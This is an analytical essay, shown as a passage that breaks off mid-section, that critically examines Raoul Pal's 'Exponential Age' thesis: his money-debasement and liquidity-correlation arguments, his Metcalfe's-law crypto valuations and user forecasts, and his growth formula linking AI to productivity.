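# Raoul Pal's Exponential Age thesis on AI, robotics and crypto

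## How the thesis began in 2021: money creation and technology investment

The Exponential Age is Raoul Pal's name for a period in which several technologies reach mass adoption together and speed each other up. Pal is a macro investor, which means he bets on growth, inflation, interest rates and currencies more than on the merits of single companies. When he first wrote about the idea in early 2021, it was mainly advice about savings. Central banks were creating money, and he thought only technology shares and crypto could rise fast enough to make up for the damage to savings. AI became central to the thesis later. By the time of his November 2026 book, Pal expected ordinary economic rules to stop working by about 2030.

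Pal worked at Goldman Sachs from 1997 to 2001 and at the hedge fund group GLG Partners from 2001 to 2004, according to The Org. At Goldman, according to Real Vision, he co-managed the European business that sold equities and equity derivatives to hedge funds, and at GLG he co-managed a global macro fund. He started Global Macro Investor, a research service for professional investors, in 2005. In 2014 he co-founded Real Vision, which sells financial interviews and research to a wider public. He also has a financial stake in the thesis. In 2021 he co-founded Exponential Age Asset Management, which offers a fund of funds in digital assets, according to Real Vision.

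A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so each increase is larger than the last. At 10% a year it doubles about every seven years, and at 40% about every two. The spread of a new product can be exponential for a while, but it slows once most possible users have the product, which gives the curve an S shape. Crypto means Bitcoin, Ethereum and other tokens. These are units of value or ownership recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. New bitcoins are issued on a fixed schedule, which is why investors who distrust central banks like Bitcoin.

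### The denominator argument

Central banks normally stimulate an economy by cutting interest rates. After the 2008 crisis, rates were already close to zero, so the US Federal Reserve and others turned to quantitative easing (QE), in which they created money electronically and used it to buy bonds. Each purchase enlarges the central bank's balance sheet, the account of what it owns and owes.

In The Investor's Podcast's *Could This Time Truly Be Different?* (2021), Pal argued that when a fund manager sells the Fed a billion dollars of bonds, the manager has to invest the cash, so it goes into shares or something else and prices rise. He said large companies can borrow for almost nothing, while households see little of the money. In his view, each unit of money also loses value because there is more of it. He compared this to water, since a thirsty person will pay almost anything for the first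 bottle and nothing for the thousandth.

Pal measured the loss in a Twitter thread of 3 March 2021. World equities had risen 263% since 2008, but they were flat when he divided them by the balance sheets of the four largest central banks. Gold had fallen about 60% on the same measure. Technology stocks had outperformed the Federal Reserve's balance sheet by 220%.

If world equities and the four balance sheets are both set at 100 in 2008, a rise of 263% takes equities to 363. The ratio between them is flat only if the balance sheets have also reached about 363. Someone who invested $10,000 in equities now has $36,300 but, on Pal's reckoning, is no richer. Gold's ratio has dropped to 0.4, which puts its price at about 145, assuming the same starting date. Pal counts that 45% gain in dollars as a heavy loss. For technology stocks he switched to the Fed's balance sheet alone, so their ratio of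 3.2 is not directly comparable with the other two.

An economist would normally divide by consumer prices instead. If those had risen by a quarter over the period, the $36,300 would buy what about $29,000 bought in 2008, nearly three times the original stake. Pal doesn't do this because young savers want to buy houses and shares, which he argued in the podcast had become too expensive for them. He said a baby boomer who began investing around 1980 could buy US equities at seven times earnings and bonds that yielded 18%, while millennials started out at record prices. That is a reasonable complaint about what a salary can buy in assets, but it doesn't necessarily make a central bank's balance sheet the right measure of everyone's wealth.

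By October 2025, Pal had turned the argument into a forecast about valuations. The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, compares a share's price with the company's yearly profit per share. Pal put debasement, his word for the currency's loss of value against assets, at 11% a year and economic growth at 2%, and concluded that P/E ratios double in about eight years. This follows if share prices keep up with debasement while profits grow only as fast as the economy. The ratio then rises by a factor of 1.11 ÷ 1.02, or 8.8%, each year and doubles in a little over eight years. But in July 2025, in Blockworks' *The Only Assets That Beat Fiat Debasement*, Pal and his colleague Julien Bittel had put debasement at about 8%, and at that rate the doubling would take twelve years.

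### Why only asset prices?

One of Pal's subscribers raised the main difficulty almost at once, in a comment under his April 2021 report on Real Vision. The subscriber pointed out that if money was losing value, everything priced in it should be affected, and asked why milk and eggs were not going up 15% a year and why wages, company revenues and earnings per share were not keeping pace with share prices.

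A second subscriber questioned a narrower step. Pal had taken the price-to-revenue ratio of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, adjusted it for the Fed's balance sheet and called the index undervalued. But price and revenue are both in dollars. If the dollar halves in value and both double, the ratio does not change. The further adjustment makes sense only if debasement raises share prices but not revenues, and the subscriber saw no reason why it would. Pal has not replied under either comment.

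His podcast account partly answers this. He says new money reaches people who own bonds, and they use it to buy other assets. Wages stay low because 76 million baby boomers and 85 million millennials compete for the same American jobs, and technology holds down the price of goods. This may well be right, but it is a different claim. If money flows into shares while eggs stay cheap, shares become more expensive relative to eggs, and a shareholder who sells can buy more eggs than before. That gain is real, but dividing share prices by the balance sheet necessarily removes it.

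Consumer prices jumped soon afterwards, which Pal had not expected. "Maybe inflation's coming back, which I don't think it can," he said in the same podcast, adding that central banks would stop interest rates from rising because higher rates would break the system. US inflation reached 9.1% by June 2022. By 2023 Pal was quoting two-year US rates above 4%.

Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributes the timing to how the money reached the economy. From 2009 to 2020 money changed hands increasingly slowly, so the Fed's purchases had little effect on consumer prices. In 2020 the government sent cheques directly to households while supply chains were breaking down. The subscriber who asked about eggs had roughly anticipated this, arguing that deficit spending financed by the Fed goes into the economy and not the asset markets. In Fortune (2024), John Greenwood and Steve Hanke gave a simpler monetarist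 explanation. They compared broad money with inflation in 27 countries for 2020–24 and endorsed the old claim that serious inflation never occurs without serious money growth. Neither account gives much support to a steady 8% or 11% a year that shows up only in assets.

Some economists doubt that QE creates much spending power. In CFA Institute's *Cochrane and Coleman* (2022), John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution described it as a swap in which the Fed takes in government bonds and hands out bank reserves, which pay interest and are in effect overnight government debt. He likened this to changing a $100 bill into ten $10 bills. Real Investment Advice makes a related argument against claims of debasement. It says that banks create money when they lend, so the money supply has to grow with the economy, and that banks held on to their new reserves after 2008.

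Cochrane's explanation for high share prices starts from the textbook formula in which the ratio of price to dividends equals 1/(*r* − *g*), where *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the expected growth of dividends. With *r* at 6% and *g* at 2%, a share costs 25 times its dividend. If *r* falls to 5%, it costs 33 times. Long-term real interest rates had fallen since the 1980s, which lowers *r*. The venture capitalist Bill Tai gave a similar explanation based on low rates on Pal's own channel, in Real Vision's *VC Legend Bill Tai* (2021). Cochrane accepted that QE signals low rates for years ahead, and he thought the Fed's readiness to step in during a crisis had raised prices by removing the worst risks. But in his account, share prices have no fixed relationship to the size of a central bank's balance sheet.

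The 2025 forecast about P/E ratios is easier to check than the original argument, and it fits the data poorly. A reader's comment at CFA Institute gives figures for 2010 to 2020, when the Fed's balance sheet grew by 178%, or about 11% a year, the same as Pal's debasement rate. The S&P 500 rose from 1,115 to 3,231 and earnings per share rose from $54 to $158, so the P/E ratio barely changed, from 20.6 to 20.4. Under Pal's formula, it would have risen to more than 45. The pattern was similar in the first nine months of 2025, though that period is too short to prove much. Fortune (2025) reports a Capital Economics estimate that the ratio of prices to expected earnings edged up from 22.3 to 22.6, with profits accounting for most of the rise in share prices.

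In a 2023 interview, Pal said roughly that money creation lifts profits as well as share prices. He attributed share prices to debasement and earnings to growth in M2, a broad measure of money that includes bank deposits. But if money creation raises both at similar rates, it would not make P/E ratios double.

### What a 97.5% correlation is worth

Pal also gave his best-known statistic in that interview. His research found a 97.5% correlation between the S&P 500 and the balance sheets of five central banks plus those countries' M2, according to Video Highlight's *Raoul Pal*, a machine-made summary. A correlation of 100% means two series move in perfect step, so the figure sounds close to proof.

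It is much less than that, because almost any two things that grow over time will correlate. If a company's sales grow by exactly 10% a year and a tree's height grows by exactly 3%, the correlation between their levels over twelve years is about 99%, almost entirely because both start low and end high. The usual remedy is to compare changes, by checking whether the index rises more than usual in months when liquidity does. In the example, this comparison would show no relationship, because neither growth rate varies.

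One River Asset Management's *Correlation is not causation* (2022) applied this warning to central bank liquidity. It opened with the 98.5% correlation between the revenues of American amusement arcades and the number of doctorates in computer science during the 2000s, a point higher than Pal's figure. Over shorter windows, which remove most of the shared trend, the relationship with liquidity fades. FXStreet's *Liquidity drives markets* (2025) compared share prices with an index of liquidity from three large central banks and found a rolling twelve-month correlation of around zero.

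Liquidity still matters. The FXStreet analysis treats it as a major background influence on markets rather than a daily trigger. Berthon and Mortier (2026), two strategists at the asset manager Amundi, write that liquidity, alongside growth and inflation, explains more than half of the performance of risky assets. This is decent support for Pal's general view that money conditions drive markets, but it falls well short of 97.5%. It also treats growth and inflation as separate causes, while Pal's strongest statements leave no room for them.

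The choice of denominator matters too. Around the start of 2021, other commentators divided the S&P 500 by M2 and found an alarming peak above the 2007 level. Price Action Lab replied that this was like dividing apples by oranges, and that the peak looked ordinary on a longer chart. In the same months, American shares looked dangerously high when divided by M2 but flat for over a decade when divided by the Fed's balance sheet. Pal first used the Fed's balance sheet, then those of four central banks, then those of five plus M2, and later a broader measure of "global liquidity". The Fed let its balance sheet shrink from mid-2022 while the S&P 500 went on to new records, so ordinary American shares were no longer flat on his original ratio.

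*The M2-Bitcoin Relationship* (CF Benchmarks, 2026) put the rolling four-year correlation between Bitcoin and global M2 at 0.4 to 0.6 for most of a decade, far below Pal's numbers, and reported that the link had broken down by the end of 2025. Over the twelve months to March 2026, global M2 grew by more than 12% while Bitcoin lost roughly 12%. Pal blamed the US Treasury for the divergence, which began in July 2025, according to *U.S. Treasury Action to Blame for Bitcoin's Break From Global M2*. In March 2026, *'Pure Chartists Think It's Over, I Don't'* (Basu, 2026) reported that he still cited historical correlations with global liquidity of 90% for Bitcoin and 97% for the Nasdaq index, and that he argued falling Treasury cash balances were now adding to liquidity. The mechanism is plausible, since markets cannot use money that the Treasury holds at the Fed. But if the definition of liquidity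 expands each time the pattern breaks, the correlation becomes very hard to refute.

### The thesis in April and May 2021

If ordinary shares only keep pace with money creation, an investor needs assets that grow faster. Pal's ratios led him to technology shares and crypto. He attributed their lead to network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. He cited Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users.

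In Real Vision's *The Exponential Age* (2021), a video filmed on 10 April, Pal called crypto a "black hole" that was sucking in the world's talent and value, and placed it at the forefront of the new period. He argued that central banks had flattened the swings in currencies and interest rates that macro investors like him depended on, so large returns had to come from elsewhere. Interest rates then rose, which undermined much of that premise.

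Pal's list of technologies grew over the following weeks. In the podcast published on 28 April, where he said that he had "only just started writing about this", he named crypto, artificial intelligence, robotics, genome sciences, autonomous driving, edge computing (which puts processing power close to the user), 5G, satellite internet and the metaverse, digital worlds in which people would earn money. The April report covered similar ground and spent enough time on the metaverse that one subscriber called the prospect "super depressive". In Real Vision's *Welcome to "The Exponential Age"* (2021), an interview filmed on 5 May, he connected technology investment to money creation. He argued that growth in asset prices was an illusion once you allowed for central bank balance sheets, and that only "exponential megatrends" offered an escape. His examples were crypto, autonomous and electric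 vehicles, AI and digital communities.

In 2021, Pal explained the convergence of these technologies mostly by timing. He said they were "all hitting at the same time", had left the laboratory, and were about to be adopted by seven and a half billion people. He also gave a few concrete links, saying that 5G would make connected devices and distributed computing practical and that crypto would supply the means of exchange for digital worlds. He did not estimate how much any one technology would speed up another, which is the part of the definition that distinguishes an Exponential Age from several good industries growing side by side.

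When the interviewer raised the dot-com crash, Pal said that it had been an early stage of an S curve and that anyone who held Amazon through a 90% fall had become very rich. He accepted that some of the new companies would fail too. His example relies on hindsight, because Amazon survived and an investor in 2000 had no sure way of knowing that it would.

AI had a small part in the 2021 thesis. In the podcast, Pal lists it second, after crypto, but doesn't explain it, and he spends longer on Tesla's self-driving software, Elon Musk's tunnels and the Starlink satellites. Self-driving depends on AI, but Pal presents it as a way to remove the cost of drivers. AI was no more prominent in October. The summary of his follow-up, Real Vision's *The Exponential Age – Adoption PART I* (2021), starts with the falling cost of computing, then covers cloud and edge computing, 5G and satellites before adding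 that AI "is running along the same logarithmic curve".

Pal invited a critic, former Goldman Sachs chief financial officer R. Martin Chavez, to debate him in Real Vision's *Challenging the Exponential Age Thesis* (2021), filmed on 18 May. Chavez expected a government digital dollar to win out over stablecoins, the tokens that private issuers peg to a currency, and he doubted that easy trading apps were good for small investors. The two men disagreed about how crypto would develop, but they agreed that blockchain technology would bring revolutionary change within a decade.

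### ARK, Kurzweil and Azhar

Pal was not the first to describe several technologies taking off together. The closest match is ARK Invest, the fund manager that Cathie Wood founded, which organised its research around five "innovation platforms": DNA sequencing, robotics, energy storage, artificial intelligence and blockchain. Wood told Goldman Sachs during the pandemic that all five were already on exponential paths and that the virus had shortened the timetable. Pal's April podcast list includes all of them except energy storage, although electric vehicles appear in May.

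Pal openly acknowledges Wood, at least as an investor. In his April report he imagined "Gen X macro cynics" calling her crazy. Real Vision's *Cathie Wood in Conversation with Kiril Sokoloff* carries his endorsement: "She has nailed the big themes. I think she is a genius." In the part of that series filmed in July 2021, Real Vision's *Cathie Wood*, she argued that the convergence of the platforms strengthens the effect of each. Pal's praise makes it likely that she influenced him, but he doesn't say in it that he took the convergence idea from her.

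ARK Invest has since tried to measure the links between technologies that Pal asserted. Its 2026 presentation, *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, scores how far each technology is likely to catalyse growth in the others, and reports that the density of these links rose 35% in a year. In one example, demand for AI creates demand for data centres in orbit, and so for reusable rockets. The scores are ARK's own judgements, and ARK sells funds that invest in these technologies. Still, they specify which technology helps which, and Pal's 2021 version rarely did.

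Pal's thesis resembles Ray Kurzweil's more loosely. Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argued in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. In Pal's thesis, technologies also speed each other up. But Kurzweil used the long history of computing to predict machines that exceed human intelligence, while Pal in 2021 was using asset prices to work out a portfolio. When Pal described the convergence in the April podcast, he focused on Musk as the innovator.

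Azeem Azhar, a British writer and investor, also used the name for a book published in September 2021, titled *The Exponential Age* in the United States and *Exponential* in Britain, according to McKinsey's *Author Talks*. The book is about the widening gap between new technology and society's ability to cope with it, so it concerns institutions more than investment. Azhar calls the technologies he covers "exponential general purpose technologies", a term he explained at a Cambridge event in MCTD's *Azeem Azhar* (2022). Pal was using "Exponential Age" in public by April 2021, five months before the book came out, so he cannot have taken it from the published title. Azhar told McKinsey that he had been thinking about the subject for a while.

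## Network effects and the crypto forecasts, from 2021 to their results

Pal's argument about money creation was a reason to move out of ordinary shares, but it gave no way to value crypto. For that he used Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the networking technology Ethernet, had promoted the rule since about 1980. Pal applied it first to Bitcoin and Ethereum and then to technology in general.

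### From pairs of users to value

The law comes from counting the pairs of users who can contact each other. In a network of *n* users, each can reach *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten users form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, a little over four times as many. In a large network the "− 1" hardly matters, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. If every pair adds the same value, the network's value roughly quadruples too.

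But most people want to contact only a few of the other users. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argued that value grows like *n* log *n* instead. One way to reach this result is to rank a user's contacts by value and suppose the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over *n* contacts is roughly log *n*, so the total for *n* users is about *n* log *n*.

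Under this rule, growing from 10 million users to 20 million multiplies a network's value by about 2.1 (2 × log(20 million)/log(10 million)). The gap between the rules widens quickly as the network grows. At 320 million users, its value would be about 39 times the original under *n* log *n* and 1,024 times under Metcalfe's law.

Odlyzko and Tilly thought the difference helped to explain the dot-com bust. IEEE Spectrum's introduction to *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly, 2006) made the same point, blaming the law for "the mad rush for growth and the neglect of profitability". In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe defended squaring the number of a network's members but accepted that the affinity between them also matters.

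### Bitcoin, Ethereum and Facebook

In spring 2021, Pal compared the prices of Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's token, from the point when each network had five million active wallets. Although the two periods were about four years apart, he said "their prices were identical", according to The Daily Hodl's *Network Effects Making Crypto Space Explode at Lightning Speed* (2021). He concluded that "the entire space is driven by network effect only".

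The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Pal compared the prices of single coins, but Metcalfe's law is about the value of the whole network, which is the price multiplied by the number of coins. There were about 16 million bitcoins in early 2017 and about 115 million ether in early 2021, so at the same price and the same number of wallets, Ethereum was worth roughly seven times as much as Bitcoin had been. If only the number of users set the value, the two totals should have matched.

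The pattern didn't last either. If ether had continued to follow Bitcoin's price with a four-year lag, it would have cost close to $50,000 in December 2025, about what Bitcoin cost in December 2021. It cost about $3,100. Pal could reply that Ethereum's user numbers had not grown on Bitcoin's timetable, but then the four-year lag was useless for forecasting.

In September 2021, Pal compared Bitcoin with Facebook. He said Facebook's users enjoyed the network while its shareholders collected the value, whereas people who use Bitcoin also own it. In The Daily Hodl's *Macro Guru Raoul Pal Compares Bitcoin to Facebook* (2021), he likened this to giving every Facebook user shares in the company. Owners have a reason to recruit more users, so the network should grow faster. This is a sensible explanation of why crypto spread. Pal also said that anyone valuing crypto on cash flow was "barking up the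 wrong tree". But Facebook's shareholders own a claim on its advertising revenue, whereas a bitcoin pays its owner nothing, so the owner gains only if someone later pays more for it.

His two *Adoption* reports, in October and December 2021, extended the idea beyond crypto. In the summary of the December report on Real Vision, Pal wrote that crypto had "already validated my exponential thesis" and that applying Metcalfe's law to other disruptive technologies would validate his approach there too. The law fits payment systems and virtual worlds, which become more useful when other people join, better than it fits factory robots or batteries. Robots and batteries may become cheaper as production grows, but they don't become more useful to their owners because a stranger buys one. Falling costs can also produce rapid adoption, but Metcalfe's law doesn't describe that effect.

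One subscriber already doubted crypto itself. He commented under the December report that Pal himself had said on Twitter that the number of new active wallets had peaked in early 2021, and he asked whether prices could fall more than people expected.

### The law's record with social networks

The best evidence for Metcalfe's law comes from companies. In *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015) found that the law fitted data from the two social networks better than three rival rules did. In *Metcalfe's Law*, the writer Gwern cites such data against Odlyzko and Tilly, whose arguments he considers poor.

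Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, repeated the exercise with later figures. They measured size by monthly active users and value by annual revenue. The table gives each rule's typical error as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest revenue.

| Value grows with | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 14.8% | 16.9% |
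| *n* log *n* | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| *n*² | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| *n*³ | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| *n*⁴ | 6.8% | 7.7% |

Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users grew 2.3-fold, from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion, while its revenue grew 10.9-fold, from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. The *n* log *n* rule fits badly here, since it would give only a 2.4-fold rise, compared with 5.2-fold under Metcalfe's law.

The cube is not good evidence of a stronger network effect, though. Facebook's revenue per user rose from about $6 to $31 in those seven years, and better advertising tools or more time spent on phones could account for much of that. Tencent's revenue grew by 19% in 2019 while its users fell slightly, from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion, which no rule based on user numbers alone can explain. Both companies are also among the most successful in their industry, and value here means revenue, which Pal told crypto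 investors to ignore.

### Testing it on Bitcoin

Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, compared Bitcoin's total market value with its active addresses on 2,782 days between July 2010 and February 2018. The best-fitting exponent was 1.69 rather than 2, so doubling the users multiplies value by 3.2. User numbers accounted for 95% of the variation in value. The team warned that such a high figure means little when both series trend upwards, a problem that also affects Pal's 97.5% correlation between shares and liquidity.

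Even so, their model, a relative of Metcalfe's law, produced one good forecast. In March 2018, it indicated that Bitcoin was too expensive, since its market value of $170 billion was at least four times what its user numbers implied. They expected user growth to support a value of between $39 billion and $77 billion at the end of the year, depending on the version of the model. The actual value was about $65 billion.

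Later research is less encouraging. An early study by Timothy Peterson reported that Metcalfe's law explained 85% of Bitcoin's price variation. In *Cryptoasset Competition and Market Concentration in the Presence of Network Effects*, Stylianou, Herlihy and colleagues (2021) point out that his updated version left out long periods when the price was far from the prediction, citing price manipulation. They examined six cryptocurrencies from their beginnings to early 2020 and found periods when value rose or fell proportionally more than the number of users, but not consistently enough to be useful for valuation.

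Baquero's review of the field, *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026), describes an analysis by Shanaev and colleagues of six mined cryptocurrencies of Bitcoin's type. The apparent effect of transactions on price disappeared once they corrected for the influence of price on network activity. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025) is more favourable. It reports that growth in new users has a significant effect on crypto prices and accounts for about 8% of the variation in returns, though this is far less than "network effect only" implies.

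The number of wallets or addresses can differ greatly from the number of people using them. One person can control many addresses, and Bitcoin's developer guide recommends a new one for each payment received. Many old addresses are dormant or permanently inaccessible. But an exchange can also hold thousands of customers' coins at one address. Ethereum addresses work more like bank accounts, so users can easily keep the same one for years. Five million active wallets may therefore represent quite different numbers of people on the two networks, which further weakens Pal's comparison.

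A rising price can also bring in users, as people hear that Bitcoin has doubled and buy some. In *Bitcoin's Power Law*, Baquero and Menezes (2026) used daily data from August 2010 to March 2026 to test whether past changes in price help predict changes in the number of addresses, and vice versa. They found both relationships, but the test statistic was two to four times larger for price predicting addresses. The link was strongest at a delay of 61 days, where the correlation was only 0.07.

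A rise in price can create the user growth that an investor then cites to justify the price. The loop also works in reverse when prices fall.

Their paper gives long-term investors some encouragement. A simple curve, in which price grows with roughly the 5.6th power of Bitcoin's age, beat standard forecasting methods at horizons of one to two years, though at one to three months the best forecast was the current price. Percentage growth along the curve slows as Bitcoin ages, so it isn't exponential. The curve implies a rise of about 180% between Bitcoin's fifth and sixth birthdays, but only 38% between its seventeenth and eighteenth.

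### The 2021 targets and the crash

In a question posted under the April report on Real Vision, a subscriber put Pal's 2021 price targets at around $400,000 for Bitcoin and $20,000 for ether. The subscriber gave these figures without quoting Pal, and asked whether the ether target had changed. Bitcoin then cost $55,000 and ether $2,750, so both would have had to rise about sevenfold.

Neither coin came close to its forecast price. Bitcoin peaked at about $69,000 in November 2021 and ether at about $4,900. The subscriber's question also implies that Pal expected ether to beat Bitcoin over the rest of the year. Ether did, gaining about a third by the end of December while Bitcoin lost about 16%.

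A year after its peak, Bitcoin had fallen by nearly 80%, to below $16,000. Several businesses and tokens that Pal had discussed with enthusiasm failed as the market fell. In spring 2021 he had marvelled at how quickly Sam Bankman-Fried built the exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Luna collapsed in May 2022. It was one of four tokens that Real Vision (2021) listed for a Pal episode recorded two weeks before the market's peak.

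Pal had also described friends who kept their savings in a stablecoin earning 8% interest and saw no need for a bank. Celsius and Voyager, two lenders that paid similar rates, froze withdrawals in 2022. He had warned that some projects in decentralised finance, which replaces banks with software on a blockchain, were "going to blow up", and said he held a basket because he could not tell which ones would.

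Bitcoin recovered from the crash, passing its old record in 2024 and reaching about $126,000 in October 2025. Pal had said in 2021 that institutions would enter the market, and US exchange-traded funds, which hold Bitcoin for investors with ordinary brokerage accounts, opened in January 2024. Anyone who bought at $55,000 and held through the crash had more than doubled their money by the peak.

Bitcoin and ether have since lost all of that gain. On 2 December 2026, *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) put Bitcoin 53% below its record and reported $6.2 billion of withdrawals from the exchange-traded funds. Three days later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *比特币大跌12%，市值跌破万亿美元* (2026) that Bitcoin had fallen 12% to $44,803 and ether was at $1,414. Those prices were 19% and 49% below the ones in the subscriber's question more than five and a half years earlier. Bitcoin recovered to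 $46,506 on 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026).

In 2021 Pal explained crypto prices by the network effect alone. By August 2025 he attributed 90% of price movements to debasement and crypto's outperformance to adoption, according to CoinMarketCap's *Raoul Pal Predicts 4 Billion #Crypto Users by 2030*. He later blamed Treasury cash balances for Bitcoin no longer tracking global liquidity. In March 2026 he argued that this cash was returning to markets, but Bitcoin has fallen considerably further since then.

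### Billions of users

Pal forecast crypto's user numbers by comparing crypto with the early internet and extending the growth curve. In an interview with the investor Anthony Pompliano, quoted by The Informer Post, he said crypto had 150 million users and was growing 113% a year, compared with 63% for the internet at the same size. He expected a billion users by 2024 and up to four billion by the end of the decade. In other appearances he gave crypto's growth rate as 165% or 185%. His most aggressive forecast, also in The Informer Post, was for growth from 300 million users to four billion within about four years.

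Crypto spread quickly, as Pal predicted, but fell short of his forecast for the first deadline. His own later figure for the end of 2024 was 659 million, about a third short of a billion. That is more than four times the 150 million he started from, and the growth continued through the crash.

His method became more cautious in 2024. In a video covered by Benzinga's *Macro Guru Raoul Pal Sees 'Perfect Chart' For 4B People*, he said crypto was growing 137% a year and had 516 million users. He assumed that growth would slow to 43%, the internet's rate after its eighth year. According to The Informer Post's account of the video, this produced a projection of 1.1 billion users by the end of 2025 and four billion by 2030, and Pal said he expected the real figure to be higher.

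Two years of 43% growth turn 516 million into 1.06 billion, so the starting figure must refer to roughly the end of 2023. Growth over the next year was 28%, already below the cautious assumption, and brought the total to 659 million at the end of 2024. In August 2025 Pal applied 43% again, to the 659 million, and kept the forecast of four billion by 2030. Crypto would have 3.9 billion users by the end of 2029 if it grew 43% a year, or 2.2 billion if it grew 28%.

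Even 28% may be too high, because nobody can tell from the early part of an S curve where it will level off. When Wheatley and colleagues fitted an S curve to Bitcoin's active users using data from 2012 onward, it levelled off at 28 million. When they used data from 2010 onward, it levelled off at 939 billion, more than a hundred times the world's population. They called long-term predictions of this kind "effectively meaningless". Pal's count may also be open to an objection from critics, reported by Live Bitcoin News, that wallet numbers can exaggerate adoption because one user can create many wallets.

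### A $100 trillion market

Pal had long estimated crypto's market value from its number of users. In one interview, quoted by The Informer Post, he said that 3.5 billion users in 2030 would mean a market of about $250 trillion, a hundredfold rise, and that this was "straightforward with just using network adoption models". Under Metcalfe's law, if the starting point was the 150 million users he gave Pompliano, a 23-fold rise in users would raise value more than 500-fold, to over $1,200 trillion. That is more than the $1,000 trillion he gave for the world's entire derivatives market. Pal was evidently using a rule under which value rises more slowly as users increase, but he didn't specify it.

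His forecast of 31 August 2025 was lower. He expected the crypto market to grow 25-fold from $4 trillion, reaching $100 trillion between 2032 and 2034. The number of users this requires depends almost entirely on the rule used to relate users to market value. The table assumes 800 million users at the start.

| Value grows with | Increase in users for a 25-fold rise in value | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
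| *n* | 25-fold | 20 billion |
| *n* log *n* | 22-fold | 17 billion |
| *n*^1.69 | 6.7-fold | 5.4 billion |
| *n*² | 5-fold | 4 billion |

Under Metcalfe's law, the required number of users is exactly the four billion that Pal predicts, so his two forecasts are at least consistent with each other. With the exponent that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for Bitcoin, about two-thirds of humanity would have to use crypto. Under *n* log *n*, the required number exceeds the human population, so some users would have to be non-human. Pal has since given that role to AI agents.

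He could also argue that debasement will account for much of the rise. If money loses 8% of its value a year against assets, as he and Bittel estimated in 2025, prices would rise about 1.8-fold over the seven years to 2032. The remaining 14-fold rise would still have to come from users.

On 6 December 2026 the whole crypto market was worth $1.71 trillion, so it now has to rise 58-fold to reach $100 trillion. The number of users would have to grow from 800 million today to 6.1 billion under Metcalfe's law, or to 39 billion under *n* log *n*.

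## After ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024: AI as the answer to slow growth

In 2021, Pal recommended technology mainly because he expected its price to rise faster than central banks could create money. By 2023 he also saw it as the way out of slow economic growth, which made AI much more important to his thesis. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, but in 2023 Pal still treated AI as one technology among several. By May 2024, he was predicting that AI would make ordinary businesses unviable within six years.

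### The GDP formula

In *3 Trends That Are F\*cking Up Our Future* (2023), a post on Real Vision's blog, Pal wrote that economies grow through population growth, productivity and debt growth. He said the populations of Japan, China and almost every Western country were shrinking, and that US debt had reached about 220% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. That left productivity as "the only dial that I think we can actually move now".

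Pal expected the Exponential Age to raise productivity and make up for the shortage of people. The post mentions AI only once, in an aside about lost jobs. Real Vision's *The Game of Investing, Vol. 12*, an undated newsletter that repeats the formula, lists AI as one of five sectors for investment, along with data networks, quantum computing, crypto and computer chips.

Debt growth is an unnecessary term in Pal's formula. Output equals hours worked multiplied by output per hour, so for small changes, output growth is the sum of the growth rates of those two. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that US business output, excluding farms, grew at an annual rate of 1.7% in the second quarter. Hours rose by 0.3% and output per hour by 1.4%, which accounts for all of the growth. If debt had grown by 5% over the same period, Pal's formula would have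 given 6.7%. The bureau has since raised the productivity figure to 2.1%, according to 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026), but no revision can leave any growth for debt to explain, because productivity is output divided by hours.

Taken literally, the formula also contradicts Pal's account of how debt built up. If GDP growth equals the sum of population, productivity and debt growth, then debt falls relative to GDP whenever population and productivity growth add up to more than zero. US debt could not have climbed to 220% of GDP while population and productivity were both rising, as they were for decades.

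Borrowing can still raise growth. A government that borrows in a recession may put unemployed people back to work, which adds hours worked, and a company that borrows to buy better machines raises output per hour. Since hours and output per hour already include these gains, counting debt separately counts them twice.

Pal's two promises, higher productivity and a substitute for the missing population, describe the same gain in two ways. If ten people use AI or robots to double their firm's output without working more hours, output per hour doubles. A statistician could instead count the machines as extra workers, in which case hours would rise along with output and productivity would stay the same.

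### The Everything Code

In June 2023, Pal built the formula into a wider theory of markets that he called the Everything Code. Its second instalment, Real Vision's *The Everything Code Part 2* (2023), traces the problem from demographics to what its summary calls the "magic money tree". As a population ages, a smaller share of people work and growth slows, so households and governments borrow to fill the gap. Since 2008, in Pal's account, much of this debt has come due about every four years, and growth has been too weak to cover the interest. Central banks create money to keep the borrowing affordable, which pushes up asset prices.

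Suppose a government owes $100 billion, equal to 100% of GDP, at 3% interest and borrows more to pay the interest. After four years it owes $112.6 billion. If the economy grows by 2% a year, it is only 8.2% larger by then, so the debt has risen to 104% of GDP. If a central bank creates $12.6 billion and buys the extra bonds, private investors don't have to buy them.

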